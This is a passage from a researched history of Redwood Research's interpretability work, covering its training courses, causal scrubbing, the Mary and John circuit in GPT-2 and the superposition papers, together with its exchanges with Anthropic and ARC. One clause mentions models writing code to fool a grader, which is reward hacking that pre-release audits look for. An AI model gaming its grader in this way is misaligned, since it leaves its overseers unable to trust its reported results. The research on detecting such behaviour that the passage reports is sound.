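Shlegeris included his own doubts in the announcement. He called this style of research "streetlight interpretability" because Redwood had chosen behaviours it expected to be easy to explain, like a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. When Redwood's researchers studied how a model chooses between "is" and "was", they found a huge number of small effects, and Shlegeris suspected that most of what language models do is more like this. He still thought the easier cases were worth studying, but that this might no longer be true after another ten projects.

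Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled that causal scrubbing had given unimpressive scores to explanations they had believed, and Greenblatt said they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began. During a week-long break in the programme, Shlegeris wondered whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and he came away more sceptical.

Anonymous critics of Redwood complained in March 2023 that it had expanded this research too quickly. They had heard that many REMIX projects failed because inexperienced people received too little guidance, and that Redwood didn't intend to continue this kind of interpretability for more than six months. They also estimated that 25–30% of Redwood's spending went to expanding projects, including REMIX, before it had a research agenda it was confident in.

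The complaint about mentoring is hard to assess because it rests on private conversations and doesn't mention specific projects. Redwood had planned some supervision by a few participants, who would arrive early to learn its tools and research directions, then advise the others, staying about two months in all. Redwood's page about REMIX describes the programme's aims and methods but doesn't list any papers from it. Participants could have published elsewhere, so this doesn't show that the research failed.

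There is better evidence that Redwood started REMIX while it was losing confidence in the research, since Greenblatt has said so. But Redwood hadn't hidden its reservations from applicants. Shlegeris wrote in the announcement that he expected the results to be worth the money, and probably the organisers' time too, but that the decision to run the programme depended partly on the value of training people. The critics acknowledged that rapid growth had been easier to defend before FTX collapsed, when money for AI safety seemed plentiful. Redwood announced REMIX about two weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Nate Thomas later came to see Redwood's fast growth as a mistake, conceding much of the critics' general point.

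### Where people went

Redwood hired three of the 28 participants in the first MLAB and three of the teaching assistants. It made an offer to a fourth participant, who took a job outside alignment. About two thirds of the participants were students who couldn't start work immediately, so Redwood may have made offers to four of the nine or so who could.

Greenblatt came to Redwood through MLAB, agreeing first to write material for the course and then to help teach it. Because he already knew enough to teach it, MLAB served more to recruit him than to train him. He started working with Redwood around December 2021, first on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, a version of adversarial training in which the adversary can describe a kind of input that would make a model fail without having to produce one. Shlegeris remembers this as an optimistic time, when Redwood thought its friends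 at ARC might make enough progress within a few months to give Redwood a good solution to alignment. Greenblatt later moved to interpretability.

In the spring of 2023 Barnes, who led ARC's evaluations team, called Redwood's community building the team's biggest single source of hires. Three employees and two people on trial had come that way. Her count covers people who had worked at Redwood or applied to it, not just alumni of MLAB and REMIX. She had taken MLAB and found it extremely valuable, though she warned that she wasn't really impartial about Redwood.

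These people joined the team that became METR, which tests what models can do, rather than ARC's theory team. Neither Barnes nor Redwood gives a figure for the theory team or for the interpretability teams at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Another possible route to ARC was MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors. In 2022 it had a small link with ARC's evaluations team but no substantial link with the theory team. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and seven mentors, and includes ARC among the mentors' organisations. The connection seems to have been Barnes, since SERI, the Stanford initiative that ran MATS at the time, named her as a mentor for that summer. SERI's list of 17 mentors for the following winter again included Barnes but no one from the theory team. One of the summer fellows, Megan Kinniment, later joined ARC's evaluations project, according to MATS's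 *Megan Kinniment*.

### What later courses kept

The second round of MLAB covered more interpretability, and participants rated their likelihood of recommending future rounds at an average of 9.2 out of 10. Redwood Research has no plans for a third round but shares the curriculum on request. Organisers in Oxford advertised a two-week version for about ten people, and Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* advertised another two-week course based on MLAB.

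The longest-lasting descendant is the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), in London. McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) wrote in *ARENA 2.0* that they had based ARENA's curriculum on MLAB and on a deep learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton of ARC. They also adopted MLAB's emphasis on exercises. This shows that Redwood's teaching material reached people who may never have met anyone from Redwood, and ARENA has spread it further. By September 2023, more than 300 people had joined ARENA's online group, and ML4Good, another training programme, had asked to reuse parts of the course.

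For ARENA's interpretability teaching, however, McDougall and O'Rourke drew heavily on free material by Nanda, who had co-written Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework*. They suggested that interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because courses like theirs provided so much material on it. If so, people in organisations that had no contact with each other might choose similar problems because they had done the same exercises.

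Some ARENA alumni have gone to the same organizations as MLAB alumni. One participant in the 2023 course joined an evaluations team at OpenAI, and ARENA listed Anthropic and METR among the places where alumni worked in its announcement for 2024.

For its ninth course, in October and November 2026, ARENA still planned to have participants build GPT-2, study induction heads and reproduce Redwood's work on Bob and Alice. The course outline doesn't mention causal scrubbing.

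## Anthropic's circuits research at Redwood

Redwood's courses taught induction heads, an idea from Anthropic's research. In his podcast with Greenblatt, Shlegeris recalled that Chris Olah and his collaborators at Anthropic had shared some of this research with Redwood before publishing it as *A Mathematical Framework*. In late 2021 Redwood split its research staff, with some continuing adversarial training and others starting on interpretability.

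Shlegeris thought the field was promising and that it would suit him because he considered himself good at inventing mathematical concepts. Christiano thought the plan was reasonable and suggested some first directions.

Anthropic's records fit this account. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) thanked Shlegeris, Nate Thomas and Christiano, among many others, for support, comments and conversations. The paper was published on 22 December 2021, so Redwood's head start was probably a few months at most. But Redwood got that head start just as it was deciding what to do next, and from a company it was competing with for staff.

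### Where a head looks and what it copies

The standard description of an attention layer puts the results of all its heads end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues cut this matrix into blocks, one for each head. The arithmetic gives the same answer, but the layer's output is now a sum:

output = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + W₃r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first head's result and W₁ is that head's block of the matrix. A researcher can therefore study each head's contribution separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total, so the researcher can also follow a contribution through later layers to the model's prediction.

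The next step was to split each head in two. At position i in the text, a head adds

A(i,1)·Mx₁ + A(i,2)·Mx₂ + … + A(i,i)·Mxᵢ

where x₁ is the list of numbers stored at position 1, and A(i,1) is the share of its attention that the head gives to position 1. The matrix M, which is fixed after training, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. A different fixed matrix determines the shares, by comparing what the model has stored at the two positions. So a researcher can ask where a head looks and, separately, what it copies from there. Interpretability researchers call these two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

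This split explains some odd mistakes in single-layer models. Suppose one head helps such a model complete both "keep it in mind" and "keep it at bay". The head attends to "keep" from either "in" or "at", but what it copies depends only on "keep". It must therefore raise the chances of both "mind" and "bay" after either word, which also makes "keep it in bay" and "keep it at mind" more likely. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues often found such errors when they read the matrices.

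A model with two layers can do more, because a head in the second layer can search for information that a head in the first layer has stored. Induction heads depend on this. In the sequence A B C D A, where each letter is a token, the first head has stored at position 2 that A preceded B. At the final A, the induction head finds that position and copies B. Without the first head, it could only match the final A with the earlier A and copy A instead of B.

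Elhage, Nanda and colleagues tested this on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. In a later correction, the team reported that a bug in its code had hidden some of the connections between heads, and that two of the induction heads also used information from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The simple pair of heads was a real mechanism, but only part of what happened even in this tiny model.

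Other researchers had already made many of the same mathematical observations, and one group had derived the same expansion of a network into a sum of paths, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues acknowledged. Elhage and her colleagues' own contribution was to use the expansion for reverse engineering. Induction heads are therefore better evidence that Redwood borrowed from Anthropic than the expansion is.

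### How GPT-2 chooses between Mary and John

Redwood's best-known use of these ideas began with advice from Shlegeris to find "the biggest circuit ever". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose a task they called indirect object identification, which REMIX participants later studied. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary".

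The model rated the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Wang and colleagues measured its preference by the difference between its raw scores for the two names. This difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

The researchers worked backwards from the answer to find which of the model's 144 attention heads were responsible, using a method they called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, then replaced one head's output with the output it produced when the sentence contained three unrelated names instead. They let this change affect the prediction directly but not through other attention heads. If the preference for Mary fell sharply, the head was contributing directly to the answer. They then used the same method to look for heads that affected those heads, and so on back through the model.

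They found a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven types. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a last group, the name movers, attend less to John. The name movers then attend mostly to Mary and copy her name into the prediction. To check this copying, Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

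Some of the 26 are induction heads used in an unexpected way. By Anthropic's account, an induction head at the second "John" should predict "went", the word that followed the first one. In this circuit, the useful part of its output is the position of the first "John", which later heads use to avoid that name. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the heads encode this position.

Eight more of the heads are spares that took over when the researchers removed all the name movers, so the preference for Mary fell by only 5%. They explain the compensation that Redwood had described when it announced REMIX. Two other heads consistently make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues guessed that these two keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

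### How complete was the circuit?

The circuit is usually said to achieve 87% of the model's performance. To get this figure, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. They left the neurons in place, so the circuit isn't a complete account of the computation. The preference for Mary fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or from odds of about 35 to 1 to about 22 to 1. The circuit uses only 1.1% of the possible pairs of a head and a position in the sentence.

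They recognised that this test was too easy. If a model has two mechanisms for the same task, a circuit with only one of them can score perfectly. So they also removed parts of the circuit from both the circuit and the whole model, and checked whether the two still scored similarly. The scores stayed similar when the researchers removed heads at random or one type at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found one where the scores differed by 3.09, which is 87% of the original preference and matches the earlier percentage only by coincidence.

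A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the answer, came within 0.1 of the whole model's score. This was closer than the full circuit came, so the simpler circuit would have seemed the better explanation on score alone. But removing components at random quickly showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict a weakness in the model. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. The prediction was correct, although the researchers conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

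Wang and colleagues cite Elhage, Nanda and colleagues for their notation and for induction heads. They also identified the heads with a test from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), another Anthropic paper. But by November 2022 both papers had been public for months, so Redwood no longer needed private access to use them. Path patching came from a different line of research, which academics had started in 2020. The early contact helps explain why Redwood had an interpretability programme at all, but it explains less about what this paper contains.

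Personal contact continued, though. Wang and colleagues listed Neel Nanda, who had helped write *A Mathematical Framework* while at Anthropic, first among the people they thanked for feedback. They also thanked Jacob Hilton of ARC.

In a February 2023 note on follow-up research, Olah listed Wang's circuit but cautioned that the analysis covered only a narrow set of sentences. He also credited Redwood with describing induction heads more rigorously in its re-test of them.

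Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because new findings can be compared with its known circuit. The task's origins are less well known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 explains the circuit but misattributes the paper to Anthropic.

### More features than neurons

Attention heads were easier to understand than neurons, which account for two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer and with which Anthropic had made little progress. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network may store more features (such as "this text is in French" or "this is a dog's nose") than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

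Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this happens in very small networks. They trained a network to compress a list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then recover the original list. The network's last step changes any negative number to zero.

Suppose the network has to store two features in a single number. It can store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If only the first is present, with a strength of 0.8, the network stores 0.8 and reads back 0.8 for the first feature and −0.8 for the second. The last step changes the −0.8 to zero, so both results are correct. If the second feature is also present, with a strength of 0.6, the network stores 0.2 and gets both wrong. But if each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, this happens only once in 10,000 cases.

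The trained networks, which had five features but room for only two numbers, behaved accordingly. When all five features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarer, the networks stored more of them, with occasional errors.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues published this on 14 September 2022. Redwood's paper followed in October. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked how a network should divide its limited space between features. They measured the space for feature i, which they called its capacity, as

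Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / [(Wᵢ·W₁)² + (Wᵢ·W₂)² + …]

where Wᵢ is the direction in which the network stores the feature. If that direction is at right angles to all the others, the capacity is 1. In the example above, the directions are 1 and −1, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The total can't exceed the number of dimensions. Anthropic had used the same quantity under the name "dimensionality", and credited Olah with its definition.

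Redwood added the idea that a network has limited capacity to divide among features, and should give each bit of it to whichever feature reduces the network's errors most. If giving a feature more capacity has diminishing returns, several features can each get a share. Otherwise, it is best to give some features a full dimension and others nothing. This let Redwood explain why Anthropic had seen features jump between these extremes.

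Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network that calculates a weighted sum of squares. In their model, a feature gets partial capacity if its importance v satisfies

2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ

where λ is the importance at which a feature gets a full dimension. The number k, called kurtosis, is larger when a feature is usually absent but strong when present. If k is 3 or less, no feature gets partial capacity. For features that are present with probability p and then take any value in a fixed range with equal chance, k is 1.8/p. Sharing therefore requires p to be below 0.6. At p = 0.1, k is 18, and a feature gets partial capacity if its importance is between about 12% and 100% of λ.

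Anthropic's networks often arranged their features in small, separate groups, such as the pair in the example, while Redwood's put all their overlapping features into one large group. This matters for interpretability because small groups make it possible to choose neurons that each mix only a few features, whereas with one large group every neuron may mix many.

### Credit in both directions

The superposition papers are better evidence of transfer than the circuit paper. In a comment published with *Toy Models*, Kshitij Sachan, then a research intern at Redwood, wrote that Redwood's work on polysemanticity was "inspired by Anthropic's work". He had reproduced many of Anthropic's experiments and found that the results depended heavily on the function applied to each neuron's output.

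Elhage, Hume and colleagues replied that Redwood's analysis had "significantly advanced our own understanding" of why networks suddenly switch to superposition. They thanked Shlegeris, Adam Scherlis and Adam Jermyn for insights into the mathematics. Scherlis and colleagues thanked Olah and Nicholas Schiefer of Anthropic for discussions, and Olah drew the figure that compares the two groups' models. The groups began exchanging ideas before either had published.

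Anthropic also discussed preliminary results with researchers outside Redwood and invited their comments. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI reproduced some of the experiments, as did Tom McGrath at DeepMind, who also found an exact solution for the case of two features and one dimension. The idea of superposition would have spread without Redwood, and Anthropic would still have had outside help with the mathematics. But the idea of capacity as a budget came from Redwood, and the acknowledgements suggest that Anthropic learned from it.

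Redwood ideas that moved to Anthropic with a person are harder to find. The most promising candidate is Jermyn, who helped develop the capacity budget with Sachan and Shlegeris and later joined Anthropic. There he wrote with Olah and others on the Transformer Circuits Thread about the interpretability team's priorities. He also worked on attention superposition, the possibility that several heads share one attentional task, much as neurons share features.

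This continued the general approach of the 2022 papers, but that approach had originally come from Anthropic. It's unclear whether Jermyn was a Redwood employee. The capacity paper lists his affiliation as the Flatiron Institute, a research institute in New York where he had worked on astrophysics. It lists no affiliation for Joe Benton, who proved that the best division of capacity is always achievable. Jermyn was also already collaborating with Schiefer on networks designed to avoid polysemantic neurons. His career shows that Redwood and Anthropic drew on the same small group of people, but he could have brought the same interests to Anthropic without working with Redwood.

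### Why Redwood gave up and Anthropic didn't

By the end of 2022, Redwood's leaders had lost much of their confidence in mechanistic interpretability, a few weeks after publishing their best-known result in the field. In their podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt gave several reasons besides the poor scores their own explanations had received.

Greenblatt's main objection was that researchers often find one mechanism and treat it as the whole explanation. If changing a component changes the output, the component plays some part, but hundreds of smaller mechanisms may together matter more. He had tried to avoid this mistake when studying how small models choose between "is" and "was". He broke the prediction down into the effects of individual words, then corrections for combinations of two words, then three. This extended Anthropic's idea of a network as a sum well beyond a pair of induction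 heads. The number of terms grew, the calculations required a great deal of compute, and he found no short description that could reproduce the model's choices. He noted that his results came from small models and might not fully apply to larger ones.

Another worry was that neural networks may have no natural parts above the level of their basic arithmetic. Biologists can talk about proteins because a protein's atoms are bound together and interact with the rest of the cell mostly as a unit. Shlegeris doubted that a transformer has anything similar, because its design does nothing to keep one group of activations separate from another. If he is right, any simpler description will lose a lot of information. This worry is close to the centre of the disagreement because Anthropic's features are an attempt to find such parts.

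The two also went through possible uses of interpretability and kept finding easier ways to get the same result. In hindsight, both thought Redwood should not have worked on interpretability. They thought some of the field had value, but that people had quietly replaced its original goal, translating a model completely into understandable code, with more modest ones.

Shlegeris attributed part of the difference to temperament. He said Redwood's researchers would start with a question they wanted to answer and be annoyed when they couldn't, while Nanda and Anthropic's team were more inclined to look for something that worked. Greenblatt worried that Anthropic might be relying on interpretability to solve most safety problems. But Shlegeris and Greenblatt said that some Anthropic staff shared their frustration and didn't talk about it publicly, and that some of the optimists there differed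 from them mainly in being more pessimistic about the alternatives.

Anthropic's publications are more cautious than this worry may suggest. In a July 2025 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Olah, Nicholas Turner and Tom Conerly described a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole. When features overlap, some of the connections between them are only side effects of the overlap. Anthropic's attribution graphs avoid this problem by explaining the model's behaviour on one example at a time. To study these connections, they returned to the toy networks of 2022. They were still working on a problem that Redwood had helped them understand, although Redwood's leaders had turned against this kind of research three years earlier.

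### Tools that did no better than reading the transcript

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), published in August by researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested whether tools that read a model's activations help people or AI systems explain its behaviour. Redwood's sceptics could easily have predicted the result.

The researchers started with unexpected model behaviours in ordinary transcripts. One model, for instance, made a coding error, possibly because of two misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. An AI agent ran 5 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour, editing the prompt and sampling new responses to see how often the behaviour still occurred.

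Another AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In one condition it saw only the transcript. In the others it could also use one of three tools up to five times. One tool splits activations into separate features, another turns them into readable text, and the third answers questions about them. The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in earlier tests, where investigators had to find what was wrong with a deliberately altered model.

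None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, and after attempts to get the agent to use the tools better. In the coding example, one tool helped by showing that the model was probably generating a random number between two limits. But in other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Their output usually included the suspected cause and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

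Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools are valuable because they provide evidence about a model's internal states that no other method can. They point out that most behaviours in their test were simple. Anthropic uses the tools before releasing a model to examine more complicated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, and often to find out what the model believed rather than what caused its actions. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from the tools as only suggestive, and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations.

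This conclusion is narrower than Redwood's. The study tested tools that read activations without changing them, whereas Wang and colleagues found their circuit by intervening in the model. The study therefore supports Greenblatt's complaint about simple alternatives more than his doubts that networks have understandable parts.

Redwood could conceivably have influenced the design. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that around early 2023 they became much more insistent on comparing any complicated method with the best simple one. Greenblatt also argued that simple tools would probably have been enough in the earlier tests by Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic, and Marks co-wrote the 2026 study.

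But Marks and his colleagues don't mention Redwood in their summary of the work, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt don't claim to have given Anthropic the idea. Scientists also routinely compare new methods with simple ones. Anthropic had compared its toy networks with a simpler linear model in 2022, before Redwood changed its mind. Marks and his colleagues also had their own reason to make the comparison. Anthropic was using these tools to assess its models before release, and in most of those assessments nobody had checked how much an investigator could have learned from the transcript alone.

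## ARC's heuristic arguments and Redwood's causal scrubbing

Redwood's doubts about interpretability came largely from causal scrubbing, a test it had invented. ARC's influence on this method is better documented than its influence on any of Redwood's other interpretability work. In *Causal scrubbing*, the researchers wrote that ARC's work on explanations had "strongly influenced" their view of interpretability. They thanked Christiano and Mark Xu, who wrote *Formalizing the presumption of independence* with Eric Neyman, for insights about heuristic arguments on neural networks. But they also said that the Mary and John study, which Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien had done at Redwood, had "strongly inspired" the method.

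In an early draft, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues called ARC's work "unpublished" and "forthcoming research". They also invited readers to apply to REMIX by 8 November 2022, the month ARC's paper came out. Redwood must therefore have heard about the ideas from people at ARC or read them in a draft. Chan and colleagues specifically credited named people for a subject those people hadn't yet published on.

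### An explanation in three parts

Causal scrubbing requires a researcher to state an explanation precisely, using two graphs and a mapping between them. The first graph represents the network, with computations as nodes and arrows showing which results feed into which. The second represents the proposed explanation, with nodes such as "is the first number above 3?". The mapping pairs every node of the explanation with its own node in the network. If an arrow joins two nodes in the explanation, an arrow must also join their partners in the network. A researcher who leaves part of the network unpaired is claiming that it doesn't matter for the behaviour under study.

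The researcher may redraw the network's graph, as long as the new graph gives the same output for every input in the data set. For example, someone who thinks a block of neurons computes roughly f(x) can write its output as f(x) plus a remainder and claim that the remainder is unimportant. This freedom is very useful, but Chan and colleagues considered it one of the biggest theoretical problems with the method.

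The mapping implies that if two inputs have the same answer at some node of the explanation, the network's activations for those inputs should be interchangeable at the matching node. It doesn't specify how the network stores the answer. Causal scrubbing tests the implication by swapping the activations.

### A toy network and two inputs

The researchers illustrated the method with a network that takes three numbers as input. Three of its nodes, A, B and C, feed into a fourth, D. The proposed explanation is that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of them is. Under this explanation, node C and the third number are irrelevant. Two of the possible inputs are (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), and the correct output for both is "true".

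| Node | What it should check | (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) | Interchangeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First number above 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Second number above 3 | Yes | No | No |
| C | Nothing relevant | – | – | Yes |
| D | Either number above 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can at the same time:

1. Pick a reference input at random. The scrubbed network will have to give the right output for this input.
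2. Start from the output and work backwards. For each node that the explanation includes, pick a random input that has the same answer there as the reference. This becomes the new reference for everything that feeds into that node.
3. For the unimportant nodes that feed into the same place, pick one input completely at random and use its activations for all of them.
4. On reaching the network's inputs, run the computation forwards with these pieces and record how wrong the output is.
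5. Repeat many times and take the average.

Suppose the two inputs are the whole data set and the algorithm picks (5, 6, 7) as its reference. Both inputs give "yes" at D, so it might pick (8, 0, 4) there. For A, it must then use an input whose first number is above 3, as it is in (8, 0, 4), so it could pick (5, 6, 7). For B, it must use an input whose second number isn't above 3, so it has to keep (8, 0, 4). It can take C from either input.

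Even A now receives a mixed input. Its first number is 5, but the others may be 0 and 4, because only the first is supposed to matter. D gets a "yes" from A and a "no" from B, so if the explanation is right, the network should still output "true". If A also depended on the third number in a way that affected the output, a few of these swaps would cause errors.

Because the algorithm follows each path through the network separately, the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Shlegeris later concluded that Redwood couldn't have done something simpler, because he wanted a single number for a whole explanation and didn't see how to get one without making all the swaps at once.

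### Matching brackets

Redwood first tried the method on a small network that it thought it already understood. The network had three layers with two attention heads each and had learned to tell whether a sequence of up to 40 round brackets was balanced. It was right on 99.99% of random sequences.

A sequence of brackets is balanced if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and if counting from right to left never gives more opening than closing brackets. The sequence "())(" meets the first condition but immediately fails the second, because its last bracket is an opening one that is never closed.

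Redwood believed the network carried out nearly this procedure. An early head calculates the proportion of opening brackets from each position to the end. Two later heads use this to check the count, and also check that the sequence begins with an opening bracket. Another head checks the nesting at every position.

The score compares three values of the network's loss, a measure of error that is especially large when the network is confidently wrong:

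score = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The shuffled loss is the network's loss when the researchers randomly assign its outputs to the wrong sequences. A score of 100% therefore means that scrubbing did not increase the loss, and 0% means that the scrubbed network did as badly as if its outputs were unrelated to the inputs.

| What the explanation covers | Loss | Correct outputs | Score |
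|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 99.99% | 100% |
| Which heads matter and what they check | 0.30 | 91% | 93% |
| The same, with details of the count | 0.53 | 87% | 88% |
| The same, with details of the nesting check | 0.68 | 88% | 84% |
| All of these details | 1.22 | 82% | 72% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 61% | 0% |

More detailed explanations allow more swaps, so they have more chances to fail. The most detailed version combined pieces from up to 51 sequences in a single run, 42 of them just for the nesting check. The drop to 72% suggested that Redwood had missed some of the paths information takes, or had slightly misidentified what the network computes.

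Causal scrubbing was good at comparing explanations. An earlier version of the explanation left out the check for an opening bracket at the start and scored 88%. Adding the check raised the score to 93%. But as Chan and colleagues noted, nobody could have known from the 88% alone that this particular check was missing.

It is harder to know whether 72% is good. The figures in the table imply that about 73% of the sequences were unbalanced. Giving every sequence a 73% chance of being unbalanced would produce a loss of about 0.58. This corresponds to a score of about 87%, well above that of Redwood's most detailed explanation. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the scrubbed network remains very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. The network still gave the right output for 82% of sequences, compared with 73% for always answering "unbalanced".

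Chan and colleagues recognised that their baseline was worse than an uninformed but sensible guess. They chose it to explain the guesses the network actually makes, and they warned that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction. A few months after publication, one of the researchers commented that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers. They would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%. With the scores they had, they couldn't tell whether the explanations were nearly good enough or too incomplete to be useful.

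### Induction heads, revised

Redwood also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer, attention-only language model. It used ordinary web text, but only passages ending in a token after which copying from earlier in the text often helps predict the next token.

The simple account, in which the head finds an earlier match for the current token and copies the token that followed it, scored only 35%. The score rose to 86% after the researchers made three changes to the account. They let the head compare the last three tokens instead of just one. They let what it searches for and what it copies depend partly on the first layer's output at the same position. They also added a special case for three first-layer heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token.

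In this case, the method exposed a bad explanation and led to a better one. The researchers thought such a precise account would have been much harder to find and trust with improvised checks. Shlegeris drew a harsher conclusion, that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people had claimed.

### How a wrong explanation can pass

A low score shows that something is wrong with an explanation, but a false or incomplete explanation can still score well. *Causal scrubbing* describes several ways this can happen.

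The simplest problem for causal scrubbing involves two features that always occur together in the data. If every text that mentions Paris is also in French, a researcher can mistake a detector of French for a detector of Paris, and no swap will reveal the error. Rare combinations cause a similar problem. Probably only one text on the web has a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at three other positions. If an explanation depends on this exact pattern, the algorithm can only replace the text's activations with themselves, so the explanation will pass the test even if it is wrong.

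Leaving out part of the network can also raise the score. A network may use a rule of thumb that isn't always reliable, and have other components that counteract it. On texts where the rule works, those components only make the network perform worse. If an explanation leaves them out, causal scrubbing will scramble them, and the rule will seem to account for more of the network's success than it does. GPT-2 small has two such heads, which make the right name less likely in the Mary and John task.

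The remaining case depends on noise. Suppose two parts of a network each add noise with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The variance of their sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8, or 3.6. If the explanation leaves out the correlation, causal scrubbing takes the two activations from different inputs, and the variance falls to 2. The scrubbed network is less noisy than the real one and may perform better, so leaving out the correlation can improve the explanation's score.

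Redwood's proposed remedy was to have an opponent add details to an explanation wherever they would change the score most. In the last example, the opponent would specify that the two activations must come from the same input, and the score would drop. The researchers defended the method on the grounds that later arguments can revise any explanation of a network, which is very close to ARC's way of thinking.

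### What came from ARC and what came from Mary and John

Most of the experimental technique came from the Mary and John study. Wang and colleagues had tested a circuit by replacing activations along chosen paths and found that an incomplete circuit could score well. Redwood turned this into a general procedure for deriving the replacements automatically from almost any explanation.

Causal scrubbing also replaces an activation with one from another input, whereas Wang and colleagues had used averages to measure how much of the model's performance their circuit preserved. Chan and colleagues argued that averages can mislead, and gave the example of a network trained with parts of it randomly switched off. The network normally uses components 1 and 2, but uses component 3 when component 2 is off. If a researcher sets component 2 to zero, or to an average that happens to be zero, component 3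 takes over and component 2 seems useless. If the researcher instead uses component 2's activation from another input, component 2 still appears to be on, so component 3 doesn't take over and the wrong information lowers performance.

ARC's influence is clearer in how Redwood thought about the result. Like ARC, Redwood accepted that later arguments could overturn an explanation. Christiano and colleagues also pointed out that even a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and nobody knows which. The best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the guess to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the original guess was closer. Similarly, a true but partial explanation of a network can give a misleading score.

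The mathematics is also similar. Chan and colleagues proved that causal scrubbing chooses inputs as randomly as the explanation allows. Among all the ways of choosing inputs that give each node of the explanation its usual combinations of values, the algorithm's has the greatest entropy, a standard measure of randomness. If two quantities each have a known distribution and nothing else constrains them, entropy is greatest when they are independent. So causal scrubbing also treats quantities as unrelated unless someone gives a reason to connect them.

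ARC may have influenced the purpose of the method too. Redwood was interested in explanations that a computer could find and check even if no person understood them. The researchers mentioned that ARC hoped to use similar explanations to get models to report what they internally represent as true. The Mary and John study did not point towards such explanations, since it aimed only for a description that people could follow.

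Causal scrubbing falls well short of what ARC wanted. ARC's ideal estimator would combine any number of arguments. Redwood tried a more flexible version of causal scrubbing, but wasn't sure how to combine two explanations in it.

Causal scrubbing also depends on running the network on samples, which ARC hoped to avoid. Christiano and colleagues accepted that seeing a circuit output 1 on a thousand random inputs is stronger evidence that it usually outputs 1 than a heuristic argument would be. But the samples don't explain why it does, and a circuit deliberately scrambled to make it unreadable could give the same result. Redwood's method falls between sampling and heuristic arguments, because the explanation determines which activations to swap, but only sampling shows whether the swaps worsen the network's performance.

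Redwood therefore seems to have taken its view of explanations from ARC, and probably also one of its main reasons for wanting them. It could have developed much of the causal scrubbing procedure from its own experiments.

### Corrections for pairs and triples

ARC and Redwood also both worked on cumulants, which measure how far quantities are from being independent. For two quantities, the presumption of independence gives E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E means the average. The exact formula has a correction:

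E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + κ(X,Y)

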